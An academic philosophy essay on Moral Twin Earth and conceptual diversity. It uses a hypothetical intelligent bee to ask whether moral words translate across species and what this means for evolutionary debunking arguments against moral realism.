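Foot was drawing on the later work of Ludwig Wittgenstein. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* explains that this approach examines how people use concepts in practice and treats the criteria for moral terms as public, so individual speakers can't stipulate them. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein says that people need to agree in their judgements, as well as in their definitions, to communicate. He compares this with measurement, where people who kept getting different lengths for the same table wouldn't count as measuring it.

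Wittgenstein gives a stranger example in *Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics*, in which people sell timber at a price that depends only on how much ground the pile covers. If someone spreads a small pile over a larger area, they agree that it is now a lot of wood and costs more. Wittgenstein suggests we would presumably say they don't mean the same thing by "a lot of wood" as we do.

A translator might say the same about the bee, who also keeps making judgements that seem plainly wrong to humans. But Wittgenstein's remark about agreement concerns people who share a language. Humans mostly agree with each other about what is wrong, and bees mostly agree with other bees, so each species can have a working moral vocabulary. We can't infer from the remark whether the two vocabularies have the same meaning.

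Davidson's argument applies across languages. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Davidson (1974) considers whether there could be a language that we couldn't translate at all. He thinks any evidence that we can't interpret some noises is also evidence that they aren't speech, but he says this needs an argument, since otherwise it just makes being translatable part of the definition of a language.

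He argues that we can't recognize something as speech without crediting the speaker with detailed beliefs and intentions, and that we probably can't do this unless we can translate what she says. It doesn't help to imagine that people from Saturn, whom we understand, can translate a language from Pluto that we can't. We would have to know that they were translating, and we would be relying on our own translation of what they told us.

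Davidson rejects the suggestion that an untranslatable language could contain mostly true descriptions of the world in concepts completely unlike ours, because he thinks we don't understand truth independently of translation. He relies on a test devised by the logician Alfred Tarski. An adequate theory of truth for German, stated in English, has to imply that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white, and likewise for every other German sentence. Nobody could check this without being able to translate German. He also thinks that every interpreter needs the principle of charity.

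### Could the bee's moral words alone be untranslatable?

One could try a similar argument about moral words alone. To recognize a moral judgement, we have to credit the speaker with a belief about right and wrong. That requires translating her moral words, which we can do only if we count most of what she says with them as true. The bee's word would then not be a moral word, since fewer than half of her 100 remarks were true when the translator took it to mean "wrong".

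This argument fails because the translator already understands the rest of the bee's language. Davidson accepts that translation can break down in one area, and says that success elsewhere makes the failure intelligible. The translator knows what the bee says about brothers, food and last night, so she can tell that the bee is blaming a sister for something, or is tormented by something the bee herself did. This gives the translator evidence that the word is a moral one, without her having to decide exactly what it means. Nobody could have evidence like this about a wholly untranslatable language.

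In his discussion of partial failures of translation, Davidson argues that when other people think differently from us, no general principle or evidence can force us to decide whether they have different beliefs or different concepts. Suppose you and a friend see a ketch, and he calls it a yawl, which is a similar kind of boat. He may have mistaken one for the other, but if he has good eyesight and a clear view, he more likely uses the word differently from you. If Davidson is right, there may be no answer to whether the bee has a different belief about wrongness or a different concept of it.

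The friend in the boat will probably stop objecting once you explain how you use "yawl", but the bee will keep objecting even after she hears how humans use "wrong". She may keep arguing only because she still wants her brother dead, so her persistence doesn't show that she and humans have the same concept.

### Good lions and good bees

Freiman thinks different standards don't have to mean different concepts. He follows Peter Geach, who compared "good" with words like "big". A gold coin is gold and is a coin, but a big ant is only big for an ant. Similarly, a good lion is good as a lion, and a good elephant is good as an elephant. "Good" means the same thing in both cases, roughly that the animal functions well as a member of its kind, but the standards differ.

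Speakers can know what "good" means and still be badly mistaken about what is good. Someone who thinks a hygrometer is for cutting bread will look for the wrong qualities in one. If one expert says good lions have sharp claws and another says they have dull ones, they contradict each other, and facts about lions determine who is right. On Freiman's Aristotelian view, being morally good is being good as a human being. If the people on Moral Twin Earth function much as we do, they contradict us when they say that good human beings maximize utility.

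But Freiman also imagines twins who are more like worker ants that can reason. They are impartial towards their kin, care nothing for their own lives, and identify completely with the interests of their group. On his view, "good human being" would refer to something different on their planet. He doesn't think this should trouble a moral realist who believes that natural facts determine moral facts, because the natural facts are different there too.

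The bee and the human then contradict each other whenever they are talking about the same species. The human is probably wrong if he says that a good bee spares her surplus brothers, and so is the bee if she says that a good human kills his. If each is talking only about their own species, they can both be right.

This fits Foot's link between morality and benefit, since different things are good for different animals. But it changes the human's complaint, because when he said that killing a brother is wrong, he did not mean that the bee was bad at being a bee. Horgan and Timmons would probably say the same about their humans and Martians, who seem to be arguing about how anyone should live. Freiman argues only that Moral Twin Earth doesn't refute Aristotelian naturalism, and he allows that the view may fail for other reasons.

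His account also doesn't tell us who has moral concepts. A cactus can be a good cactus without being able to judge anything.

### Grading the four agents

| Test | Bee | Spider | Pebblesorter | Magistrate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foot: a link to harm or benefit | Passes | Fails if she counts only harm to herself | Fails unless incorrect heaps do harm | Passes |
| Cuneo and Shafer-Landau: enough of the fixed points | Probably passes | Fails | Fails | Passes, though the test may not apply to her |
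| Gibbard: norms for guilt and anger | Passes | Fails | Passes if what she feels is guilt | Fails unless she learns them from others |
| Joyce: authority, desert and how individuals treat each other | Passes | Fails | Passes in part | Passes |
| Wittgenstein: agreement with other speakers | Passes | Unclear, since she lives alone | Passes for small heaps | Passes |
| Davidson: a mostly translatable language | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
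| Freiman: a standard for her kind | Has one | Has one | Has one | Has one |

The bee has a moral word by any of these tests, so the human can't dismiss what she says by denying that she has a morality. But her word could still mean something different from his, as Dogramaci's conceptual diversity implies.

The magistrate lacks the Pebblesorter's feelings, but I think she has the better claim to moral concepts because she has the subject matter, which the Pebblesorter lacks. If the human disagrees with the magistrate about whether an act is wrong, he can point out that it hurts someone, and she will treat this as relevant. The Pebblesorter won't care how a heap affects anyone, though she may change her mind about it if he arranges the pebbles in equal rows.

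Pentars lack friendship and love, and they also care mainly about pentagons. Either difference might have led some survey participants to doubt that a Pentar could be wrong about a stabbing. Researchers could separate the two by asking about an emotionless alien who objects to stabbing because it hurts people, and another alien who feels guilty only about pentagons.

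## Disagreement between speakers who mean different things

The human and the bee seem to disagree about her brother. Hare, like Horgan and Timmons after him, inferred from disagreements like this that the speakers mean the same thing by their words. They assumed that people who mean different things by a word can only talk past each other when they use it.

Speakers who mean different things can still contradict each other. Suppose one person says that John isn't tall, meaning for a philosopher, and another says that he is tall, meaning for a basketball player. As Plunkett and Sundell point out, they can't both be right, because anybody who is tall for a basketball player is also tall for a philosopher.

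People can even disagree when everything they say is true. Suppose one person says that a helium nucleus has one proton, and another replies, "No, it has two." On a familiar theory of number words, "one" strictly means "at least one", so both statements are true. But the first speaker believes and conveys that there is exactly one proton, so the second is right to object.

Plunkett and Sundell conclude that we can't infer anything about what speakers' words mean from their disagreement alone. To infer a shared meaning, Horgan and Timmons would first have to show that the conflict is between the literal meanings of the two sentences. If they could show that, they would already have most of the evidence needed for a shared meaning, and the disagreement would add very little.

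### Conflicting attitudes and conflicting plans

In 1937, Charles Stevenson described a conflict that doesn't depend on meaning. One person wants to go to the cinema and another wants to hear a symphony. They can agree about the film, the orchestra and the price of the tickets and still disagree about where to go.

In *Ethics and Language* (1944), Stevenson held that disagreement in attitude requires the parties to have opposed attitudes to the same thing, and at least one of them to have a motive for changing or challenging the other's attitude. He thought that moral arguments usually involve conflicting beliefs as well, but that the conflict of attitudes determines which beliefs are relevant and when the argument ends. If the bee thought the stores were nearly empty and the human showed her they were full, she might spare her brother, and the argument would end. In fact they already agree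 about the stores, but the human can still try to move her with a vivid description or a pleading tone, which Stevenson counted as persuasion rather than as giving reasons.

In *Thinking How to Live* (2003), Allan Gibbard argues that concluding that one ought to do something is, roughly, planning to do it. People can make such plans even for situations they will never be in. For example, someone who wonders what Caesar ought to have done at the Rubicon is working out what to do if they were Caesar, in his circumstances.

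The human can plan in this way for being the bee, with a hungry hive and a surplus brother. He plans to spare the brother, while the bee plans to kill the brother. Nobody in her position could do both, so they disagree in plan. They don't disagree in plan about food just because only the bee eats pollen, since the human may well plan to eat pollen if he is ever a bee.

Neither kind of conflict requires anyone to have a false belief about the world. The person who wanted to go to the cinema, for example, made no mistake. Gibbard allows the human to call the bee's plan mistaken, but the human expresses his own plan when he does so, and the bee can likewise call the human's plan mistaken.

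### Arguing about a word by using it

Plunkett and Sundell describe a third kind of conflict, which does involve words. Oscar and Callie have both just tasted the chili they are cooking for a party. Oscar says that it is spicy, and Callie says that it isn't spicy at all. They agree about how it tastes, and no fact about their situation determines how hot a dish must be to count as "spicy". Oscar sets a lower threshold than Callie, and what each of them says is true by their own threshold.

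They care about the threshold because once everyone in the kitchen agrees that the chili is spicy, nobody will add more spice. Oscar could have said, "We should use 'spicy' in such a way that it covers this chili", but he makes the same point by calling it spicy. Plunkett and Sundell call this a *metalinguistic negotiation*, a dispute in which people argue for a certain use of a word by using it that way.

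People also negotiate the meanings of words that seem less flexible than "spicy". The philosopher Peter Ludlow heard a heated debate on sports radio about whether the racehorse Secretariat belonged on a list of the greatest athletes of the twentieth century. Both sides knew how fast he had run and what he had won. One side used "athlete" for animals as well as people and the other only for people, so each may have said something true. They kept arguing because calling someone an athlete is a way of honouring them. Stevenson made a similar point in 1938, arguing that people often try to change which facts make a word of praise or blame apply.

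Speakers can negotiate over how to use a word only if there is a function they both want it to serve. Oscar and Callie share one because they are seasoning the same pot of chili. If Callie were writing a menu for another restaurant, she could let Oscar call his chili whatever he liked.

Plunkett and Sundell suggest that Moral Twin Earth may work the same way. Suppose "morally right" means maximizing utility when Bob the Earthling says it, and obeying Kant's categorical imperative when Chris the twin says it. Bob says it is often morally right to lie to make people happier, and Chris says it never is. Both statements are true. But whatever people call "morally right" tends to govern how they treat others and what they hold each other responsible for, and Bob and Chris want different concepts to have that influence.

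### Separate planets, one planet and a common law

Suppose the human's and the bee's moral words refer to different things, so that both are right about the killing in their own senses. Whether they still disagree depends on which kind of disagreement is meant and on how they are living.

| Kind of disagreement | On planets that never meet | On one planet | Writing a common law |
|---|---|---|---|
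| In attitude, on Stevenson's definition | No | Yes | Yes |
| In plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Negotiation over a word | No | Only if both need one word for the same purpose | Yes |

If the human and the bee live on separate planets and have never heard of each other, neither has a motive to change the other's attitude, so they don't meet Stevenson's second condition. Without that condition, whether they disagree in attitude depends on how far their aims extend. If the human wants the brothers around him to live and the bee wants her own hive to survive, both can get what they want. If he wants no brother to die anywhere, she frustrates his wish every time she kills one, though he will never find out. They disagree in plan either way, because his plan never to kill a brother covers hives he will never see.

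Plunkett and Sundell also want to allow for disagreement between people who never talk. They mention David Lewis and Hegel, who disagreed about philosophical method more than a century apart. Similarly, before Bob and Chris meet, they already have conflicting views about which concept should organize people's lives, although they can't negotiate over a word until they talk. Their views conflict only if Bob and Chris have opinions about more than their own communities. For example, a bee who thinks that bees should live by the bee concept, and that other species should live by whatever concept they choose, doesn't disagree with the human.

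Suppose that the hive is in the human's orchard and he has hidden one of the brothers in his barn. The human and the bee want incompatible things for that brother, and each has a strong motive to change the other's mind. They don't need to negotiate over a word, because each can learn the other's language. Both can agree that handing over the brother would be wrong in the human's sense and a duty in the bee's, but they would still want incompatible things for him.

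*Theory-Indexed Moral Contextualism* (Suarez, 2021) describes a test that helps to show that this dispute is not merely verbal. A traveller believes that people "pass away" but never "die". He attends a baker's funeral in a region where everyone says that the baker died. If he secretly translates "died" as "passed away", he can agree with everything the mourners say, and no further dispute will arise. If he believed instead that people sleep for three days and come back to life, secret translation wouldn't hide the difference for long, because he would expect to see the baker again.

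The bee could live secretly among humans by translating "wrong" as "what humans call wrong". She would never have to say anything that they would dispute. But they would find her out as soon as they left her alone with a surplus brother, because she would kill him. The two species would still be in conflict over what to do, even though translation had stopped their statements from contradicting each other.

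Speakers who mean different things by a word have a reason to argue over its meaning when they share a law that uses it. Suppose that humans and bees settle in one valley and draft a law that expels anyone who "wrongfully" kills another inhabitant. The human says that killing a surplus brother is wrongful, and the bee says it isn't. Each may be right in their own sense of the word, but the court needs a single sense to decide whom to expel, and both want its decisions to be predictable. So each argues for their own sense to become the legal one.

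Plunkett and Sundell give a real case of this kind. The United Nations defined torture as inflicting severe physical or mental suffering to obtain information or to punish. The US Justice Department at one time counted only pain that rose to the level of death, organ failure or permanent damage to an important bodily function as torture. Two officials who use these different definitions can argue about whether waterboarding is torture and both say something true, but the choice of definition still matters a great deal to prisoners.

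The human and the bee could avoid the word "wrongful" by voting on a law against killing brothers. They would then not be negotiating how to use a word, in Plunkett and Sundell's sense, but they would still vote differently. They might also prefer to keep the word, because calling conduct "wrongful" condemns it, and each side has a reason to want the other's conduct condemned.

### What contact would change

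Horgan and Timmons expected that humans and Martians who met and mixed would argue about morality. Merli (2002), in *Return to Moral Twin Earth*, doubts that such a meeting would give either side new reasons if both had already thought hard enough. The Moral Twin Earth argument needs the Earthlings and their twins to arrive at different moral theories at the end of their inquiries. By then, the Earthlings would have considered and rejected a theory like the twins', even if nobody on Earth had ever defended it.

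Merli thinks these better-informed Earthlings would deny that the twins meant the same thing by "right". He argues we should trust their judgement over our own first reaction to the story. He also suspects that the two inquiries might not reach such different conclusions, because few moral theories may survive sustained criticism. For example, people who accept some duty to promote good results may find it hard to avoid becoming consequentialists.

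However, nobody has finished an inquiry of this kind, and contact between humans and bees could make a large difference before the end of inquiry, even if it would add nothing at that point. A human who has never lived through a famine might learn something from the bee about what a community will do to survive one, and the bee might learn something from the human about what it is like to lose a brother.

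Laura and François Schroeter think that contact can change what words mean. On their view, people share a meaning by taking part in one tradition of using a word, even if they apply it differently. When a daughter argues with her father about whether eating meat is wrong, each assumes without checking that the other is using "wrong" to talk about the same thing, and they adjust what they say in response to each other. The Schroeters compare this to jazz musicians playing without a score by listening to one another. If the speakers' understanding of a word doesn't diverge too far, it has a single meaning for all of them, which is whatever makes the best sense of the tradition as a whole.

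The human and the bee have no such tradition while they live on separate planets, so on this view their words don't yet share a meaning, even if they have the same practical role. But they could create a tradition by talking. In the valley, judges of both species would cite earlier rulings about "wrongful" killing, object to some and extend others to new cases. After a few generations, a human and a bee who disagreed about a killing might be contradicting each other.

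For the Schroeters, the arguments between humans and bees in the valley are part of what an interpretation of the word has to make sense of, so a minority that keeps objecting may be right. On Truth-Max, by contrast, the more numerous bees are likely to determine what the word means. But if bees keep treating mercy as a crime and humans keep treating it as a virtue, their understanding may differ too much for any single interpretation to fit both. A new tradition also would not show that the first human and bee to meet had meant the same thing by the word.

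### The question of what to do

On the metalinguistic account, Bob and Chris disagree about which concept *should* guide people's lives, but to disagree about that, they apparently need to share the concept of what one should do. Plunkett and Sundell acknowledge that their approach is harder to apply to basic words like "ought", whose meaning we can't explain with other evaluative words. Elliott and Isserow faced a similar problem with "reason". If the human's "should" and the bee's "should" also differ in meaning, each can truly say, "Everybody should use my concept."

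Merli proposes a way to fill this gap. A person can know what morality, prudence and etiquette each require and still have to decide which to follow. Two friends who agree that a trip would be financially crazy might still disagree about whether to go. One might call it crazy to keep them at home, while the other says the same thing to encourage them to go anyway. Similarly, an Earthling and a twin who understand each other's moral words still have to decide whether to follow morality or twin-morality, and they can disagree about that.

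Merli is willing to follow Boyd in treating "right" and "wrong" as words for natural properties that may differ between planets. But he suggests that an all-things-considered judgement about what to do expresses acceptance of norms instead of describing a property. The human can then accept that the killing is a duty in the bee's sense and still disagree with her about whether to do it.

Michael Rubin rejects Merli's reply. He points out that Merli couldn't also be a realist about this final "ought", because the original argument would apply again. We can imagine another pair of planets on which different properties regulate the use of "what ought to be done", and people from the two planets would still seem to disagree about what to do. An expressivist account of the final "ought" avoids this problem, but Rubin thinks it creates another for a realist. Realists often support their view by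 citing problems with expressivism, such as the Frege–Geach problem about moral words in "if" sentences. If Merli's defenders solve these problems, they weaken the case for the realism they are trying to protect.

*Desacordo Moral, Negociações Metalinguísticas e o Argumento da Terra Gêmea Moral* (Kavetski 2025) develops this into a dilemma for Merli's defenders. If they ignore the problems of expressivism, half of their theory lacks support. If they solve those problems for "what ought to be done", the same solutions should work for "wrong", and they will have less reason to be realists about "wrong".

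The dilemma is serious if moral judgements are just judgements about what to do. Kavetski thinks they may be, and cites Hare's view that moral principles take priority over all others. But Merli's view that the two are separate is fairly plausible. Someone who puts his own interests above morality seems wicked or weak-willed rather than confused about what moral words mean, and it makes sense to ask whether one should always do what is right. Kavetski replies that questions about what to do stay open too, since people argue about whether society ought to permit genetic enhancement. That shows only that they haven't yet decided what to do, whereas Merli's point is that someone who has decided has no further practical question to ask.

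Kavetski also objects that Merli hasn't given an example of disagreement without shared meaning, because Earthlings and twins share a meaning for "what ought to be done". This is true, but a realist may not need such an example. The intuition about Moral Twin Earth is that the two sides really disagree, and Merli can explain it without supposing that they share a meaning for "right".

### Disagreement without shared reference

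Geirsson (2003), in *Moral Twin Earth*, reports the intuition that the Earthlings' and twins' moral words refer to different properties and that the two communities can still have moral disagreements. Horgan and Timmons hadn't allowed for this combination. Putnam asked his readers only what "water" refers to, whereas Horgan and Timmons ask about reference and disagreement together. Geirsson says they need an argument to connect the two, and that once they give one, they are no longer relying on intuition. Khoo and Knobe's results about Jim and the alien give him some support.

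Geirsson explains how such a disagreement is possible by distinguishing what a word refers to from what a speaker uses it to refer to. For example, two neighbours might see a man in the distance. One takes him for Jones and says, "Jones is raking leaves." The other takes him for Smith and says, "Smith isn't raking leaves, he's digging." The names refer to different people, but both neighbours use them to refer to the man they see, so they disagree about what he is doing.

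It is hard to find anything that corresponds to that man in the case of the human and the bee. They can both point to the killing, but they agree about what happens in it. A realist who says that they both have *wrongness* in mind has to explain what makes this true of the bee, which was the original problem. Rubin rejects Geirsson's reply too.

Geirsson himself does not defend Boyd's theory. In his example, a substance that looks and feels like gold, but has a different atomic structure, is found everywhere that gold is now. Geirsson argues that Boyd's theory would count this substance as gold, because its visible properties would regulate how people used the word. He agrees with Saul Kripke that it would only be counterfeit gold.

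### Whether these replies save moral realism

Kavetski's main objection is that Plunkett and Sundell explain the wrong disagreement. An Earthling and a Twin Earthling seem to disagree about whether lying is right, which is a moral question, whereas a negotiation over "right" is a disagreement about how to use the word. So even if the two speakers are negotiating, the moral disagreement that Horgan and Timmons noticed still needs an explanation.

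Plunkett and Sundell can answer with an example about cars. Martha and George argue about whether Subarus are good cars because they have to decide which car to buy. Their argument is about Subarus, but it matters because of that decision. Similarly, the human and the bee argue about "wrongful" because the court's use of the word will settle what happens to brothers. This answer works well in the valley, where the choice of word also determines the law, but less well on separate planets, where the speakers share neither a word nor a decision.

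Kavetski is more generous about another objection, from the philosopher Herman Cappelen. If outside causes determine what a word means, as Boyd thinks, speakers may not be able to change its meaning by negotiating. Kavetski answers that Boyd expects people to keep revising their moral theories, and that deliberation can influence how they use moral words without determining the meaning by itself.

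The replies from Merli, Geirsson, and Plunkett and Sundell try to explain how two communities can disagree when their moral words refer to different properties, but they still allow both communities' moral claims to be true. David Copp accepts that the communities could disagree even if both sides' claims are true. He thinks "good" may be the best translation of the twins' word even if the two words apply to different acts, partly because both communities use their words to guide conduct and advise their children. Suarez reports that Horgan and Timmons answered that this still leads to standard relativism.

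Suarez accepts that result for sufficiently strange speakers, and imagines aliens who call an act good if it accumulates enough nitrogen. If a human says it is wrong to kill for nitrogen and an alien denies it, both might be right. Many realists could accept this about the aliens, whose principles seem to have little to do with morality. Realists would find it harder to accept about the bee, who cares about her community and feels remorse when she thinks she has failed it.

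## What follows for evolutionary arguments against moral truth

Realists who think that the human and the bee contradict each other usually want to say that the human is right. They then have to explain how evolution gave humans true moral beliefs and bees false ones. Street (2006) argues in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* that realists can't explain how evolution could have led anyone to the moral truths that realists believe in, and that we should therefore give up moral realism.

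### Street's dilemma

Street begins with how natural selection has influenced what people value. People almost everywhere think they have a reason to help their children and to repay those who have treated them well. Hardly anyone thinks altruism is a reason to punish someone. Creatures who saw kinship as a reason to attack someone would have left few descendants.

Sharon Street thinks that natural selection gave people simple tendencies, like the pull a bird may feel towards feeding its young, rather than finished moral judgements. She thinks these tendencies still influence what people judge once they can talk and reflect. If humans had evolved more like bees or other social insects, they might have seen their own survival as good only to the extent that it helped the community.

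Street then asks realists how this influence relates to the moral truths, which on their view don't depend on anyone's attitudes. If there is no relation, natural selection could have led people to those truths only by luck, and most moral beliefs are probably false. A realist may answer that people can correct for this influence by reflecting on their values. Street replies that people can test a value judgement only against other value judgements, and natural selection has influenced those too.

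The realist can say instead that natural selection favoured ancestors who recognized moral truths. Street calls this the *tracking account* and treats it as a scientific hypothesis competing with others. She prefers the *adaptive link account*, which says that ancestors who judged that they should care for their children did care for them, and so left more descendants, whether or not the judgement was true. This explanation doesn't need any moral truths, and its mechanism is clearer. A creature that fails to notice a fire may burn to death, but it is hard to see what would happen to one that failed to notice an irreducibly moral fact. The adaptive link account also explains why people tend to favour their own group over outsiders, a tendency that many of them reject on reflection.

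The bee example makes the tracking account look less plausible. Suppose hives whose members felt a duty to kill surplus brothers had enough food for the winter, so the sense of duty spread. The adaptive link account explains the human's horror and the bee's sense of duty in the same way. A realist who sides with the human has to say that humans were detecting moral truths and bees were not, although the bees' moral sense helped them survive just as well.

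A realist might suggest that moral insight is a by-product of other abilities, as the ability to do astrophysics seems to be. Street thinks an ability as specialized as moral insight is no more likely to have arisen by accident than the human eye. The bee is a further difficulty, because she reasons as well as a human does and has come to the opposite conclusion.

### Ruse's extraterrestrials

In 1985, two decades before Street, Michael Ruse wrote "Is rape wrong on Andromeda?", a chapter on extraterrestrial evolution, science and morality. The following year, he set out an evolutionary case against objective morality in two papers.

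Ruse (1986) argues in *Evolutionary Ethics* that morality was an efficient way to make humans cooperate. Cooperating by instinct, as ants do, would have left them unable to respond when circumstances changed, and calculating the benefits of every act would have been too slow to save a child from a speeding bus. Believing that they ought to help each other worked better, so long as they thought the obligation was objective.

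Ruse concludes that this objectivity is an illusion. He compares it with the messages that bereaved parents believed they received from dead soldiers through Ouija boards during the First World War. Once we know why the parents believed they were hearing from their sons, we don't need to look for a further justification of the messages.

Ruse and Wilson (1986), in *Moral Philosophy as Applied Science*, imagine intelligent aliens who consider cannibalism, incest and the killing of parents highly moral. If humans had evolved from different ancestors, they might have felt equally sure that such acts were moral. Ruse and Wilson infer that nobody can translate one species' ethical code into another's. They add that if moral truths exist independently of us, cannibalism may be obligatory.

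These two remarks are hard to reconcile. If the aliens' moral words have no translation, the aliens aren't saying that cannibalism is obligatory in the human sense, and their opinion gives humans no reason to think that it might be. But Ruse and Wilson may only mean that the two codes have no principles in common, in which case the aliens and humans could still contradict each other.

### The odds for a hundred species

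Dogramaci adapts a metaphor from Street's later work and describes arguments like hers as a moral lottery. Suppose that n communities hold moral views, no two of which can both be true. Their chances of being right can't add up to more than 1. If no community is better placed than the others, each has the same chance, which is at most 1/n.

Suppose 100 species, including humans and bees, share one concept of wrongness but have incompatible moral views. The human view has at most a 1 percent chance of being right. If the chance that one of the species is right is only 50 percent, the figure drops to half a percent.

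This limit applies to whole moral codes. On a single yes-or-no question, such as whether it is wrong to kill a surplus brother, 100 species can give only two answers, so many of them will be right together. To produce 100 incompatible codes, we need at least seven such questions, which allow 128 different sets of answers. Suppose that every species gives a different set, and that the species split evenly on each question. If nothing favours any species, the human has at most a 1 percent chance of being right about all seven questions, but a 50 percent chance of being right about brothers. He would do as well by tossing a coin. That is bad enough for a realist, though it doesn't show that most of the human's beliefs are false. To show that, the debunker needs questions with many possible answers, such as how many strangers' lives are worth as much as one brother's. (A debunker is someone who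 uses the origins of moral beliefs to discredit them.)

Now suppose that each of the 100 species has its own moral concept, and that each concept picks out a different property. The human says that killing a brother is wrong₁, and the bee says that it isn't wrong₂. If the properties can vary independently, no species contradicts another, so all 100 could be right in all their moral judgments, and their chances of being right no longer have to add up to 1 or less.

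Species with different concepts could still all be wrong, just as 100 students who answer 100 different exam questions can all fail. To be right, they also need a connection between what they say and what their words refer to, which Truth-Max provides. By the translator's count, 90 of the bee's 100 remarks were true if her word referred to damage to the hive. If the other species were right as often, a typical moral remark would have a 90 percent chance of being true, however many species there were.

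Dogramaci therefore thinks Street relies on disagreement without arguing for it. Street points out that people could have judged that infanticide is laudable, or that they should scream at purple things. These possibilities make our judgements look lucky only if the people in them are using our concepts. But the facts that determine what creatures believe also determine which concepts they have. A history that led people to praise infanticide might have given them a different concept, one that applied to infanticide.

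In an intermediate case, the 100 species fall into four groups of 25, and only members of the same group share a concept. Each species then has at most a 4 percent chance of having a wholly correct code. So the debunker can't work out the odds just by counting the moral codes that evolution might have produced. She also has to know which codes are about the same thing.

### Bogardus and the selves we might have been

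Bogardus, in *Only All Naturalists Should Worry About Only One Evolutionary Debunking Argument*, looks for the principle about knowledge that debunkers rely on. He rejects most of the candidates and finds only one argument that remains a threat, which he calls the Argument from Symmetry. exapologist (2015), a philosophy blog, sets out a parallel argument about colour. With "moral" in place of "colour", it goes roughly like this:

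1. Natural selection gave us a moral faculty that produces adaptive beliefs, and did not select it for producing true ones.
2. So we can't say that if our species had evolved elsewhere and formed moral beliefs by the same method, those beliefs would have been true.
3. It isn't clear that we are better placed than the many selves we could easily have been, who disagree with us about morality.
4. So our moral beliefs are not knowledge.

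The third step mentions disagreement. If the human's ancestors had lived like hive-bees, he might have called it a duty to kill his brother. That possible self disagrees with him only if both use the same concept of duty. If conceptual diversity is true, they probably don't, so the human doesn't need to show that he is better placed to judge.

Humans could have evolved a honeybee's eyes, but few people would conclude from this that we don't know tomatoes are red. Dogramaci's comparison with colour suggests that humans with such eyes would have had different colour concepts, so they wouldn't have contradicted us. Anyone who thinks the parallel argument about morality succeeds has to explain why moral concepts don't vary in the same way.

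Bogardus thinks the Argument from Symmetry leaves naturalists with three options. They can abandon moral realism, accept a form of rationalism that doesn't fit naturalism, or reject naturalism. Rationalism presumably helps because someone who can grasp moral truths by reason is better placed than a counterpart who can't. Dogramaci's reply would give naturalists a fourth option, denying that the counterparts disagree with us.

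The argument also depends on what kinds of beings we could have evolved into. Richards (2019) argues, against Ruse and Wilson, that no species could have a radically different morality. He agrees that human morality evolved much as Darwin proposed, but he thinks moral judgements are objective and that we can't even coherently conceive of a fundamentally different moral system. Erik Wielenberg has a milder doubt, according to Utopia or Dystopia's *Would AI and Aliens be moral in a godless universe*. He says social insects are so different from humans that it is hard to tell whether the laws of nature would permit Street's insect-like people.

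Nothing in the bee's description seems incoherent, so Richards needs more than an appeal to what we can conceive. Wielenberg's doubt is harder to dismiss. If a moral species could never have evolved from anything like a hive-bee, humans could not have become such a species. But a debunker could still use the example of lions or bonobos, which Street also mentions, or of humans whose instincts differed a little from ours.

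### What Street counts as realism

Street considers the possibility that different communities mean different things by their moral words. She imagines a realist who says that "good" rigidly designates whichever natural property our actual attitudes pick out. If that property is N, N would still be good even if we had valued something else. But other creatures could say the same about M, the property their own attitudes pick out. The two communities would then be talking past each other, and neither would be mistaken.

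She accepts that a view like this escapes her dilemma, but she doesn't count it as genuine realism. For her, a genuine realist must hold that the two communities may be using "good" in the same sense and that one of them may be wrong about what is good. So she can answer Dogramaci that the premise of disagreement comes from the realists she is arguing against, who want to say that the bee is mistaken.

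Dogramaci defends a weaker realism, which claims only that some moral truths don't depend on anyone's attitudes. That claim is compatible with conceptual diversity. If he is right about meaning, he has defended it against the lottery argument, but his defense doesn't cover a realist who agrees with Horgan and Timmons that the two sides of a moral dispute between planets can't both be right. That realist still has to explain why his own side is more likely to have found the truth.

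### Coincidence without disagreement

A debunker can also reply that she doesn't need disagreement. Suppose all 100 species agree with the human about everything. Then there is no lottery, but we can still ask why natural selection, which favours whatever helps creatures reproduce, should have led any of them to moral truths.

Ruse makes this point using only one species. He imagines two worlds that are identical except that only one has an objective ethics. Perhaps God wants people in one world to look after the sick, and doesn't care what they do in the other. Natural selection would work the same way in both, so people in both would think they ought to look after the sick. Philosophers call such a belief *insensitive*, because people would hold it even if it were false.

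The force of Ruse's argument depends on what the moral truths are. If they are God's commands, we can easily imagine a world without them. But many realists think the basic moral truths could not have been different. In their view, there is no possible world in which it is fine to torture a pig for pleasure, so it is unclear what we are supposed to imagine when Ruse asks what people would have believed in such a world.

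Dogramaci's view leaves even less room for the second world. On his generous view of properties, the property that people mostly condemn exists in both worlds. If people use "wrong" the same way in both, Truth-Max makes the word refer to that property in each. So even if God gives no commands in the second world, most of what people there say about wrongness is still true.

Street's worry about coincidence has a similar answer. She asks why the judgements that helped our ancestors reproduce should also be true. If the bee's word refers to damage to the hive, the tracking account explains this quite plausibly, because bees who could tell what damaged the hive would have had a better chance of keeping it alive. Street allows that natural selection could make creatures good at recognizing ordinary natural facts. But she objects that a realist must then work out which natural facts are the moral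 ones, and can only do so by relying on values that natural selection has shaped. On Truth-Max, that reliance does no harm, because the way people apply a moral word helps determine which facts it is about.

A realist who thinks reference has little to do with how people apply a word can't use this answer. On Williams's account, a whole species could reasonably and consistently misapply "wrong". Even if every species happened to agree with humans, Williams would still have to explain to the debunker how they had all come to apply the word correctly.

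### Luck in concepts

Dogramaci himself raises the objection that conceptual diversity may only replace luck in whether our beliefs are true with luck in which concepts we have. He calls this a lottery of concepts. The human no longer has to worry that his beliefs about wrongness are false, but he could easily have had the bee's concept instead. He would then have killed his brother while believing, truly, that it was his "duty".

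Matti Eklund develops the worry in *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017). He imagines a community whose words "good", "right" and "ought" have the same practical role as ours but apply to different things. Its members might be correct about what they "ought" to do in their sense, and always do it, but still not do what they ought to do in our sense. Eklund wonders whether one community's way of living could be the right one independently of the concepts that either community happens to use.

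This question is hard to express, as Eklund accepts. When the human asks which concept people ought to use, he and the bee may again each truly answer "mine". Asking which concept is *better* doesn't help if the bee has her own sense of "better" too. If the human invents a neutral word, he has to give it a meaning. Someone can then ask why people should be guided by that word, and "should" raises the same problem.

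Shamik Dasgupta's "Realism and the Absence of Value" (2018) casts doubt on the idea that the right concept is the one that picks out the more natural property, and not only for morality. Many metaphysicians think it is better to describe emeralds as green than as grue because green is the more natural property. Dasgupta objects that calling green "natural" doesn't explain why anyone should prefer to talk about it, since people who describe things as grue could make up a complimentary name for their favourite properties too. So even if wrongness is more natural than damage to the hive, a realist would need to explain why its naturalness gives anyone a reason to live by it.

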